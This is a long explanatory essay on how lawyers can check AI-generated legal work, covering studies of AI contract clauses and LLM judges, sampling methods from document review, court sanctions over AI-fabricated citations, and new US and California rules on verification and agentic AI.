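AI tools can also write clauses that fail to address a risk. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) tested contract clauses written by four small, cheap models: GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The prompts covered 22 types of clause, 34 ways a clause can fail, and contracts with businesses, consumers and governments. The paper reports 8,956 scored clauses, but the numbers in its results add up to 8,869.

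The scoring system, LENS-CRAFT, rates each clause from 1 to 5 on nine dimensions, such as legal soundness, completeness and risk allocation. The clause's overall level is the worst of these ratings.

| Level | Meaning | Share of clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-ready | 23.9% |
| 2 | Generally safe | 16.8% |
| 3 | Ambiguous or risk-prone | 36.3% |
| 4 | Problematic or potentially unenforceable | 22.9% |
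| 5 | Highly dangerous or likely to cause litigation | Under 0.1% (7 clauses) |

Three AI models scored the clauses. Each rated a clause and then ranked the others' ratings without knowing whose they were, and the top-ranked rating became the result. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also being tested. It doesn't seem to have favoured itself, since it had the largest share of clauses at levels 4 and 5 (27.9%, compared with 12.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano). People reviewed about 10% of the outputs. The paper doesn't report how often these reviewers agreed with the AI scores, and it leaves studies of agreement between raters to future work.

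About 59% of the clauses were at level 3 or 4. Narayanan and Singh take this to mean that most clauses needed legal review or redrafting before use, but the figure depends heavily on the rule that a clause's level is its worst rating on any of nine dimensions. If each dimension independently had a 10% chance of a rating of 3 or more, 61% of clauses would reach level 3 or above. Slightly harsh AI judges could therefore produce most of the 59%. The prompts also targeted known weaknesses, so clauses from ordinary drafting might get better ratings.

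The rule still makes sense for missed risks. In one example, GPT-5.4 Nano limited a provider's liability to the fees paid but left out the usual exceptions for fraud, breach of confidentiality and intellectual property infringement. Such a clause can be clear and grammatical, so an average of nine ratings would hide the omission.

A reviewer can't use the 59% to decide how many clauses to read, because it applies only to these four models and prompts and doesn't show which of her own clauses are bad. Narayanan and Singh suggest using the levels to choose which clauses to read, with a lawyer reading everything at level 3 or above. The remaining 41% would go out unread, and their safety would depend on how often the AI judges overlook an omission, which the study doesn't measure.

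### Whether a tool can tell which outputs need a lawyer

The chatbots tested on Indian contract law made most of their errors with high confidence, so the simplest approach, asking the tool how confident it is, can miss most errors. In John and colleagues' results, sending a lawyer only the verdicts with a confidence score below 9 would have caught eight of the 40 errors.

The chatbots did worst on the 2018 statute, which made it much harder for courts to refuse specific performance, an order to carry out the contract. One scenario depended on a rule that the wronged party must give 30 days' written notice before hiring someone else to do the work, but Perplexity invented a seven-day period. Another concerned whether the statute applies to contracts made before it. India's Supreme Court answered that question in 2022 but recalled its ruling in late 2024. Meta AI treated the law as settled,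 with a confidence score of 10.

John and colleagues suggest that the many older judgments outweigh the newer statute in what the models have learned, although they couldn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a recent change to the statute seems a better reason to escalate than a low confidence score, because a lawyer can check for that change without relying on the tool to detect its own mistake.

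The same study surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across invented citations several times rated how often they checked AI citations at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. If people learn to check from the errors they see, they will learn very little from risks the AI misses, because those are harder to notice.

A more promising approach is to have a second model check the answer point by point. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits an answer about a contract into separate points, tags each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point the answer left out, tagged "missing". In one example, an answer about payment terms correctly gave the 45-day deadline for paying invoices but left out that the supplier could suspend its services if the customer paid late, which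 the system added.

Splitting answers this way helped lawyers agree about errors but not about relevance. Two lawyers who rated 150 answers agreed on correctness 77% of the time when they rated each answer as a whole, and 88% of the time when they rated its separate points. Agreement on relevance, which includes whether anything important is missing, stayed at about 53%. It would be hard for any tool to detect omissions reliably when lawyers disagree this much about what counts as an omission.

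The researchers then used the scores to decide which answers a lawyer could skip. An answer qualified if the system found no incorrect points in it and gave it a relevance score of at least 0.80 or 0.85, depending on the dataset. They estimate that this saves up to 50% of review time on their own contracts and up to 30% on a public dataset.

The 50% saving is for non-disclosure agreements only, and the saving across all nine contract types is about 31%. The calculation for the public dataset also assumes that the skipped answers would have taken as long to review as the rest. They were probably quicker to review, since a one-line answer about governing law is more likely to be skipped than a long one about indemnities. The real saving may therefore be smaller.

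A bigger problem is that the pass mark allows omissions. An answer with four correct points and two missing ones has a relevance score of exactly 0.80, so it passes on the researchers' own contracts. Lawyers who checked the passing answers on the public dataset gave them average scores of 0.96 for correctness and 0.86 for relevance. These are good averages, but a missing point could still be an unlimited indemnity. Failing any answer with a "missing" tag would be a safer way to guard against missed risks, though fewer answers would pass.

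This stricter rule would catch only the omissions that the second model detects. To find out how many the model misses, lawyers have to read some of the answers that passed.

### Sampling the documents that a tool sets aside

Litigation lawyers have done this kind of check for years. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the dispute, which is called discovery in the United States and disclosure in England. The collections can be very large. *Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Chhatwal, Keeling and colleagues, 2019) describes a matter in which attorneys labelled 688,294 documents, of which only 41,739 (6%) were relevant. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label example documents, and the software learns from them how to sort the collection.

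Chhatwal and colleagues propose showing lawyers the short passage that best supports each "relevant" classification. This makes the documents that the software found quicker to check, but it can't show what is in the documents it set aside. For those, lawyers use a random sample:

1. The tool finds 9,600 relevant documents, which lawyers confirm, and sets aside 80,000 as irrelevant.
2. Lawyers read a random 2,000 of the 80,000 and find 10 relevant ones, or 0.5%.
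3. If the same rate holds for all 80,000, the tool missed about 400 relevant documents.
4. The collection therefore contains about 10,000 relevant documents. The tool found 9,600 of them, so its recall is about 96%.

Another random sample of 2,000 might have contained 6 relevant documents, or 15. Allowing for this at 95% confidence, the tool missed between about 190 and 740 documents, so its recall is roughly 93% to 98%. A smaller sample would give a much wider range. One relevant document in a sample of 200 would also give an estimated recall of 96%, but with a range of 81% to almost 100%.

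The 0.5% rate alone is weak evidence that the tool found most of the relevant documents. If the tool had found only 100 relevant documents and missed the same 400, the rate among the documents it set aside would still be 0.5%, but recall would be 20%. The other side in a lawsuit should therefore ask for the recall estimate and its range.

American courts began to accept technology-assisted review in 2012, with *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a New York discrimination case involving about three million emails. Judge Andrew Peck approved a plan that included reading a random sample of about 2,400 documents the software had rejected. He reasoned that the rules of civil procedure don't require perfection, and that manual review also misses many documents. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* in 2015, he described it as settled law that courts will let a party use the method if it wants to. England's High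 Court approved the method in 2016 in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property*.

Later orders dealt with the check in more detail. In the *Broiler Chicken* price-fixing litigation, a 2018 order required lawyers to read 2,000 randomly chosen documents that the software had excluded, mixed with 1,000 that people had already reviewed. The lawyers weren't told how the documents had been classified. A lawyer who knows that the software rejected a document may be quicker to reject it too.

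By 2025, document review companies such as Relativity were selling tools that use a language model to check each document against written instructions, so lawyers no longer have to label thousands of examples first. The sampling arithmetic stays the same because it depends only on what lawyers find in the documents the tool sets aside. The courts' reasoning should still apply for the same reason, although the other side may want to see the instructions.

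Lawyers usually improve a language model's instructions by looking at its mistakes on a sample. If they then measure recall on that same sample, the result will be too high, because they have already fixed those mistakes. They need a fresh sample for the final check, and another if the vendor changes the model. Yadav and Gurugubelli found miss rates from 4.5% to 18% across models given the same clauses and instructions.

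### Sampling contracts rated green

A company can use the same method on its existing contracts. Suppose a tool has reviewed 4,000 supplier contracts and rated 3,000 of them green. Lawyers read a random 300 of the green ones in full, including the schedules, and find none that should have had a worse rating. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. Here that is 3/300, or 1%, so the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the green ratings are wrong.

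That could still be as many as 30 contracts, and the error rate counts them all equally, however much each mistake costs. If 29 of them each contain a small problem that costs $2,000, the total is $58,000. If the thirtieth contains an uncapped indemnity that leads to a $5 million claim, it costs more than 80 times as much as the others combined.

Sampling is also a poor way to find that one contract. A random sample of 300 from the 3,000 has a one-in-ten chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the lawyers would have to read 2,850 contracts, almost as many as they would without the tool.

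It makes more sense to search all 3,000 contracts for the few clauses that could do the most damage and use the sample for everything else. The company could have a second tool check each contract only for an indemnity without a limit. A tool with Gemini 3 Flash's average error rates would wrongly flag about 570 contracts. Lawyers could dismiss those in about 48 hours at five minutes each, whereas reading 2,850 contracts at an hour each would take 2,850 hours. The tool would still miss about one in 22 of the unlimited indemnities, and perhaps more, because earlier models did badly on uncapped liability. Searching the text for phrases such as "hold harmless" and reading every contract above a certain value would each catch some of those.

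### Single contracts and written opinions

The main objection to sampling is that it needs a fixed set of documents. A written legal opinion has no set of rejected documents to sample, because the arguments, cases and facts that the AI left out aren't stored anywhere.

The objection seems right for individual opinions. A firm can still use sampling to judge whether a tool is good enough for a type of work, especially when the documents are short and similar. Garfield.Law, an English firm that uses AI to recover small debts, relies partly on sampling. A firm could have senior lawyers redo 50 past opinions from scratch and count what the AI versions left out. This would be expensive, and if none of the 50 AI versions had a serious omission, the firm could conclude only that the rate of serious omissions is probably below 6%.

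A single contract is easier to check for missed risks, because the lawyer can work from a short, fixed list of expected clauses. The payroll lawyer could ask the tool about each of CUAD's 41 categories. At GPT-5.2's average error rates, about 26 of the answers would be "absent", and one or two of those would be wrong. She doesn't have time to check all 26, but she can check the few where a missed clause would do the most harm. One of the four lawyers Enguehard and colleagues interviewed already does a similar check, searching the contract for keywords to confirm that an answer hasn't missed anything.

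For a written opinion, a lawyer would have to make the list herself, ideally before reading the AI's draft. This might take ten minutes on a familiar question, but on an unfamiliar one, where she is most likely to need the tool's help, she may have to do much of the research first.

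## The signature on a court filing: from Mata v. Avianca to the Tenth Circuit rule

A client may never check a written legal opinion, but a court filing goes to an opponent who wants to find mistakes in it and a judge who can punish the lawyer for them. Court decisions are therefore the best guide to who is responsible for AI work that nobody checked.

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. One lawyer researched a brief with ChatGPT, which invented several cases, and a colleague signed the brief without reading them. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, the two lawyers filed what they presented as the text of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to the legal data company Vaquill (2026), he found bad faith, partly because of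 "false and misleading statements to the Court".

The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* didn't need a rule about AI because Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already applied. Under that rule, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her position. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

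England's High Court took a similar approach in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. In the other, a claim for about £89 million against a bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court but chose not to start proceedings. The court said that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it in any professional work, including advice to clients.

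### Delegating the check to a paralegal

In California, a paralegal can help with the check, but a lawyer has to do it too. *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a July 2026 appellate decision that Reason quotes at length, concerned a brief with fictitious quotations. The lawyer had used AI to add material during breaks in another trial and asked his paralegal to verify it. She had checked an earlier draft and believed he had verified the additions himself.

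The court held that the plan would have been wrong even without the misunderstanding, because under the State Bar's guidance "a lawyer must review all outputs". The court relied on *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), which requires lawyers to read the authorities they cite and determine whether those authorities support the argument. The lawyer had to pay $1,500.

The court also thought the quotations should have made him suspicious. They stated exactly the proposition he needed, one supposedly came from the California Supreme Court 26 years earlier, and he had found none of them when he researched the same issue for the trial. A lawyer reviewing any AI output could look for the same warning signs.

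Having another lawyer check the citations doesn't necessarily protect the lawyer who signs. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the lawyer gave the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the judge ordered him to pay $2,500. In the English bank case, the High Court found it extraordinary that the solicitor had relied on his own client's research.

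Under these decisions, a paralegal can still confirm that each case exists and that each quotation matches the original, but the signing lawyer has to read at least the main authorities and decide whether they support the argument.

### Local counsel who sign late

Lawyers from elsewhere often need a local colleague, admitted to practise in the court, to sign or file their brief, and that colleague may receive it shortly before the deadline. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* summarises a Delaware federal case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors.

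Signing late didn't excuse the local counsel from the duty, though it may have reduced the punishment. His willingness to accept responsibility may have helped as much, which makes the case a poor basis for expecting leniency.

Other judges have less patience with lawyers who trust their colleagues. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), the Eastern District of Oklahoma found AI misuse in a series of filings, including a motion for sanctions against the other side, and wrote that the filings were "trusted, but never verified". By June 2026, an ABA Journal article reposted by Currier (2026) was reporting that more courts were "coming down on 'non-offending counsel'".

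Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that they overwhelmingly came from solo practices or small firms, where there may be no colleague to do a second check. Some involved local counsel who had filed another firm's brief.

### Whether an AI policy protects the firm or the lawyer

According to Brinsa, the judge in *Leiske* treated Richards, Layton & Finger's AI safeguards as exceptional circumstances that relieved the firm of joint responsibility under the Delaware court's own Rule 11. The firm had adopted a policy in July 2025 that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training.

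The lawyer had no such protection, even though he headed the firm's subcommittee on AI. He was also running its trial of an AI search tool, Perplexity Enterprise, which the firm had yet to clear for wider use. The policy probably made his position worse, since it described the review he had failed to do. The lawyer had already taken several AI courses and led the firm's own training, so the judge didn't order more.

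But a policy has to require the right check. The lawyer in *Del Biaggio* also had a protocol that required "human verification of all outputs", but it failed because it allowed a paralegal to do the verification. In *Ayinde*, the High Court told the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms to take practical measures against AI misuse, and warned that courts would ask in future whether they had. Many firms still have no formal AI policy and would struggle to show that they had taken such measures.

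### What counts as a proper correction

The opponents in *Leiske* told the court in January 2026 that the brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks around the invented passages but gave the same inaccurate account of the cases. Courts have objected to several responses of this kind.

| Case | What the lawyer did after the problem emerged | Result |
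|---|---|---|
| *Leiske v. Kidd* (Delaware, 2026) | Removed the quotation marks and left the false descriptions | $2,500 |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | Deleted the fake cases and left the statements of law that they had supported | $110,204, the largest US figure involving a lawyer in Vaquill's count |
| *Del Biaggio v. Bansen* (California, 2026) | Withdrew the misstatements more than three months later, just before oral argument | $1,500 |
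| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Gave evasive answers when the court asked about the citations | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Asked to correct the filing without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from practice before the court |

The amounts don't measure the effect of bad corrections alone, because the cases also differed in the number of fake citations, and some totals in Vaquill's count include the other side's legal fees. But in *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the courts said that a more honest response would or might have led to lighter sanctions. *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) likewise attributes the *Fletcher* penalty to both the fake citations and the evasive answers.

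*Lnu* gives the clearest instruction: "immediately alert the court and opposing counsel of the error and disclose its source". *Leiske* and *Couvrette* show that the lawyer also has to reread the authorities and withdraw any argument that depended on the error. An honest account of the cause matters too. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake and didn't mention AI. The Justice Department's own investigators found that he had intentionally violated his duty of candour.

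### The rules that followed

Several American courts responded in 2026 with rules that spell out the check.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must confirm or ensure | Possible penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Part 161 (in force 1 June 2026) | Lawyers who use AI | They have carefully reviewed the paper, and it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material | Sanctions, payment of the other side's fees, professional discipline |
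| Florida, Rule 2.515(d)(2) (amended 28 May 2026) | Lawyers | The legal authorities exist, and the filing cites them accurately | Sanctions for false citations |
| Tenth Circuit (in force 1 January 2027) | Lawyers and people who represent themselves | A human has checked that the authorities exist, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments | Loss of the argument, the document or the whole appeal; fines, fees and professional discipline |

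New York's rule permits AI and doesn't require lawyers to disclose it, according to the New York State Bar Association's notice *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026). The rule builds on an older one under which a lawyer's signature already certifies that a filing isn't frivolous. Individual judges can add their own requirements.

Florida's rule covers every cited authority. *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515* (Mills, 2026) describes it as a certification by attorneys, with explicit sanctions for AI-generated false citations. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the certification is that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The second version of the *Leiske* brief might have passed that test, since its cases were real and the false quotations no longer had quotation marks.

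The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, adopted a rule on 20 November that would cover the *Leiske* brief. According to *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, the filer must confirm that the cited decisions support the arguments. The court can penalise the lawyer who signed, the client, or both. A client could therefore lose an appeal because the lawyer didn't check the cited decisions.

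*10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) describes the requirement as human review of filings that use AI. A human isn't necessarily a lawyer, so a paralegal's check might satisfy the certificate, though it wouldn't be enough in California. The lawyer would still be responsible for what she signed.

A rule that applies only to AI-assisted filings also depends on lawyers knowing they have used AI. In November 2026, two High Court judges in England criticised a senior prosecutor's explanation for citing an imaginary case. The case apparently came from an AI response to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). A lawyer who thinks of this as an ordinary web search might not realise such a rule applies. Florida's approach avoids this problem because it covers all citations.

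Connecticut's judges went further by requiring lawyers and people who represent themselves to independently verify AI-produced evidence as well as citations, and those who don't could lose the case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

It isn't clear that courts needed new rules. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered one and decided against it in 2024, after lawyers argued that existing rules were enough. It still sanctioned the lawyer in *Fletcher*. The Tenth Circuit had strong powers too. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), it rejected an appeal on its merits and, in the alternative, dismissed the appeal as a sanction for misusing AI.

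The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, accepts that lawyers already had to check their filings, but says the court kept seeing unchecked AI-assisted filings, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). A certificate might prompt a hurried lawyer to look again, but the Oklahoma court in *Mattox* already had guidelines on AI disclosure and certification, and the lawyers broke both them and Rule 11. The list of what to check is probably more useful than the extra certificate.

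### How many incidents courts have recorded

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the main database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

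Some of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, about 944 of its cases date from before 2026. But it held only an estimated 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin must therefore have added more than 200 older cases since then, and the recent quarters will probably grow too. An increase of a third would take the third quarter to about 500, above the first quarter's current figure. The fourth-quarter drop looks too large to explain this way, although the latest weeks also have the most cases still to find.

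The figures for American lawyers don't show a fall over the longer term. Vaquill counted 207 entries involving lawyers in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people who represented themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Many cases ended in a warning rather than a punishment. Only 116 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers recorded a professional sanction. Where a sum was recorded, the median was $3,000.

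The database is also a poor guide to which tools are safe, because Vaquill found that about four in five of the American lawyer entries didn't identify the tool. Some 30 to 40 entries named a product sold to lawyers. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real sources still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools have since improved, but lawyers who use them still have a duty to check the results.

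British counts depend on which cases are included. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases in October 2026. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026.

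None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without anyone noticing a mistake. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, "all things considered". The Fifth Circuit (2026) was more worried in February, writing in *Fletcher* that the problem "shows no sign of abating". *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the court also noted a shift towards false quotations and misstatements of law. If that shift continues, the count could fall partly because the remaining errors are harder to find.

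### From citations to risk ratings

Much of this applies to the payroll lawyer reviewing the "high risk" liability clause. A paralegal could confirm the quotation from clause 14.2 and search for amendments, but the lawyer should read the clause and decide what it means. She is still responsible for her approval even if a colleague sends her the rating ten minutes before signature.

The decisions on corrections apply too. Suppose she discovers that clause 22 overrides clause 14.2. If she deletes the quotation but leaves the "high" rating, she makes the same mistake as the lawyer in *Leiske*. She has to reconsider the rating and any advice that relied on it.

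A lawyer can't verify a risk rating the way she can verify a citation. Anyone can look up a cited case in a public record, and Hicks describes free tools that help people do so, but no record shows whether a clause is "high risk" for a particular company. The lawyer can certify that she has read the clause, the amendments and the playbook, but the rating is still a judgment after she signs.

Courts also have trouble with filings that lack legal judgment. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes polished filings that cite real cases but show no sign that a lawyer has thought about the argument. Such a filing could satisfy a rule that requires accurate citations.

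The new rules also deal mainly with what is in the filing rather than what the AI left out. American lawyers have a separate duty to disclose certain authorities that go against them, but the standard rule covers only those they know about. A lawyer who relied on AI research might never learn of a case the AI missed.

The biggest difference between court filings and contract advice is who looks for mistakes. In *Mata*, *Leiske* and *Del Biaggio*, the opponents found the errors and had good reason to tell the judge. Contract advice usually stays between lawyer and client, and a mistake may come to light only years later, when the company suffers a loss and perhaps sues its lawyer for negligence. *Ayinde* extends the duty to check to this kind of advice, but courts seldom see it, so the lack of a similar database for risk ratings is weak evidence of how often they are wrong. The payroll supplier's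 lawyer may be the only other person to read clause 14.2 closely, and has no reason to mention that it also limits compensation for leaked employee data.

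## How much checking is enough: the ABA opinion and California's proposed rule

The new court rules list what a lawyer must confirm before she files a document. Contract reviews have no such list, so she has to infer from her general duty of competence how much to check. The American Bar Association (ABA) lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. California's State Bar proposed in March 2026 that lawyers verify any output they use for a client, but softened the wording in June.

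### What Opinion 512 allows

The ABA issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. It is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules for lawyers. Under the opinion, a lawyer may need less "independent verification or review" if a tool is made for legal work or does one narrow job, particularly if her past experience with the tool gives her "a reasonable basis for relying on its results".

One of the opinion's examples is close to contract risk rating. A lawyer wants AI to summarise many long contracts, so she tests the tool on a few of them first. If those summaries are accurate, she may not have to read the whole set herself.

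Mississippi's bar has copied the passage about past experience into its own ethics opinion. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) argues that both bars are wrong. Opinion 512 itself calls AI tools "a rapidly moving target", so last year's experience is a poor guide to this year's version. The contract example also leaves out how important the contracts are, the consequences of missing a provision, and whether the test contracts resemble the rest. The article would accept a recent test of the same tool on the same kind of documents, but only as support for a first pass.

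The criticism is strongest for legal research, where looking up a citation takes little effort and one invented case can lead to sanctions. For a large set of contracts, a careful lawyer can add most of the missing conditions to her own test.

### California's drafts and the new statute

In August 2025, the California Supreme Court told the State Bar to consider adding its AI guidance to the official comments on the state's conduct rules. The court also asked the Bar to address agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human involvement.

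The State Bar of California's ethics committee proposed new comments on six rules in March 2026. The comment on competence would require a lawyer to "independently review, verify and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client, according to ABA Journal's *State Bar of California proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*. LawSites took "any output" literally, titling its 2026 article *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output*.

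The committee replaced that sentence on 12 June, after the first round of public comments. The new version, summarised in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires a lawyer who uses AI to exercise professional judgment about "all aspects of that use", including the inputs and outputs. The express duty to verify now covers only legal authorities, whether the lawyer cites them to a court, a client or anyone else.

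Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) describes the revision as broadening the competence requirements. The revision does broaden their scope by covering inputs, which the March sentence didn't mention. But it also requires less of a lawyer who reviews risk ratings. The express duty to verify wouldn't apply to the payroll contract's "high" rating, because that rating rests on a clause and a playbook, not on a statute or a case.

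The practical difference may be small, because the State Bar's separate Practical Guidance explains what professional judgment involves. The State Bar's board approved an updated version in May. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) reproduces the text, which tells attorneys to exercise judgment by "reviewing, verifying, and correcting AI-generated outputs" with the skill that the matter reasonably requires. The update drops a sentence from the 2023 version that described the guidance as guiding principles rather than best practices. Although the guidance isn't a conduct rule, courts use it, as the *Del Biaggio* decision shows.

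A second round of comments closed on 6 August. In that round, Jonathan Morris, a Los Angeles litigator who had supported the committee's plan to apply existing duties to AI, addressed the June draft in *Supplemental Public Comment* (2026). His firm's summary lists agentic AI and "proportionate review and verification" among the issues he raised (Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *GRSM Partner Jonathan Morris Submits Supplemental Comments to California State Bar*). The amendments are now open for comment until 12 January 2027, according to the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page. They can't take effect until the Supreme Court adopts them.

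California's legislature has moved faster. The governor has signed Senate Bill 574, which applies from 1 January 2027 (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*). Under the bill, a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI and must take "reasonable steps" to verify the accuracy of its output (California Courts Newsroom, 2026, *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI*). According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier version, the duty also covers AI material that other people prepare for the lawyer. The bill requires personal verification only for citations in court filings. For everything else it requires "reasonable steps", a standard closer to Opinion 512 than to the March draft.

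### Both standards applied to 400 contracts

Suppose a company's lawyer has run a tool over 400 supplier contracts, and the tool has rated 340 green and flagged the other 60 as yellow or red. Reading a contract in full takes her an hour, and comparing a flagged clause with the playbook takes 15 minutes.

Under Opinion 512, she could read 40 randomly chosen contracts in full and compare her ratings with the tool's. About 34 of them would be green. If the tool got all 40 right, she would check only the flagged clauses in the remaining 54 yellow and red contracts and leave about 306 green ones unread. The whole review would take about 54 hours. By the sampling arithmetic that litigators use, she could then be 95% confident that no more than about 27 of the other 360 ratings were wrong. If she relied on past experience instead of testing the tool, she would need only 15 hours, but she could not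 set such a limit on the number of wrong ratings.

The March draft would require her to read far more. She can confirm a red rating from a single bad clause, but a green or yellow rating also depends on the contract containing nothing worse. To verify those ratings, she has to read the whole contract, including the schedules. A lawyer could argue that the tool's report is one output and that checking a sample verifies it, but the words "any output" make that argument difficult.

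| Standard | What it requires | What the lawyer reads | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion 512 | Checking in proportion to the tool and task | 40 contracts in full, and the flagged clauses in 54 others | About 54 hours |
| California's March draft | Verification of any output used for a client | Nearly all 400 contracts in full | Nearly 400 hours |
| California's June draft | Professional judgment about all aspects of the use | Probably the same as under Opinion 512, plus the playbook and the list of files the tool received | A few hours more than Opinion 512 |
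| Senate Bill 574 | Reasonable steps to verify accuracy | Probably a sample and the flagged clauses, with more reading where a mistake would be expensive | Depends on the contracts |

The June draft's attention to inputs is useful because hundreds of ratings could be wrong for the same reason if the tool applied an old playbook or never received the amendments. The lawyer could discover either problem in an hour or two by checking the inputs. Reviewing a sample of ratings might also reveal the missing amendments, but only if she looked for amendments that weren't in the tool's files.

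The March draft requires too much checking for most of these contracts. Few companies would pay for an hour of a lawyer's time to confirm that a $3,000 cleaning contract is harmless. Opinion 512's example has the opposite weakness, because the lawyer could leave the company's largest contract unread if it was green and outside the sample. She could fix this by also reading the 20 most valuable contracts, which would take at most 20 hours.

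### Agents and the steps behind a rating

Both standards are harder to apply to an AI agent. Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, describes a lawyer who asks an AI system to find the gaps in an opponent's brief, research the counterarguments and draft a response. The system plans the work, searches and corrects itself before the lawyer sees anything. She may miss errors in the earlier steps if she verifies only the final draft, but verifying every step means redoing the work. Stephens also asks who counts as the supervising lawyer when a system runs overnight.

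Stephens works for Steno, a company that sells services to lawyers, and has an interest in rules that allow AI agents. The article appeared in July but quotes the March wording, which the committee had already replaced. The phrase "all aspects of that use" could cover an agent's intermediate steps, although the State Bar's summary of the June draft doesn't mention agents.

The objection applies to the 400 contracts too. Suppose an agent collected the files, matched each amendment to its contract and chose which version of the playbook to use. If it attached one supplier's amendment to another supplier's contract, the rating could be wrong even if the quotations from the amendment and the playbook were accurate. A lawyer could read every page of the file the agent assembled and still miss the mistake, unless she noticed the wrong supplier's name.

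Stephens imagines regulators declaring that thorough verification of the final output is enough. That would make the rule workable but leave the errors Stephens describes undetected. A better compromise might be to check the few steps where one mistake would affect many ratings. For example, the agent could list every amendment with the contract it was matched to, and a paralegal could check the list against the company's records in an afternoon.

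Under California's Practical Guidance, attorneys must not let an AI agent make substantive legal determinations, give legal advice, or prepare and file pleadings without meaningful supervision and review. Before using an agent, they have to understand how much it can do unprompted, which data it can reach and what safeguards it has. More autonomy requires more oversight, and attorneys should reassess the system when the vendor updates it or when they give it a new kind of task. This shifts some of their attention from the output to the design of the process. The guidance doesn't settle which steps they have to inspect, or whether a green risk rating that nobody reads counts as a "substantive legal determination".

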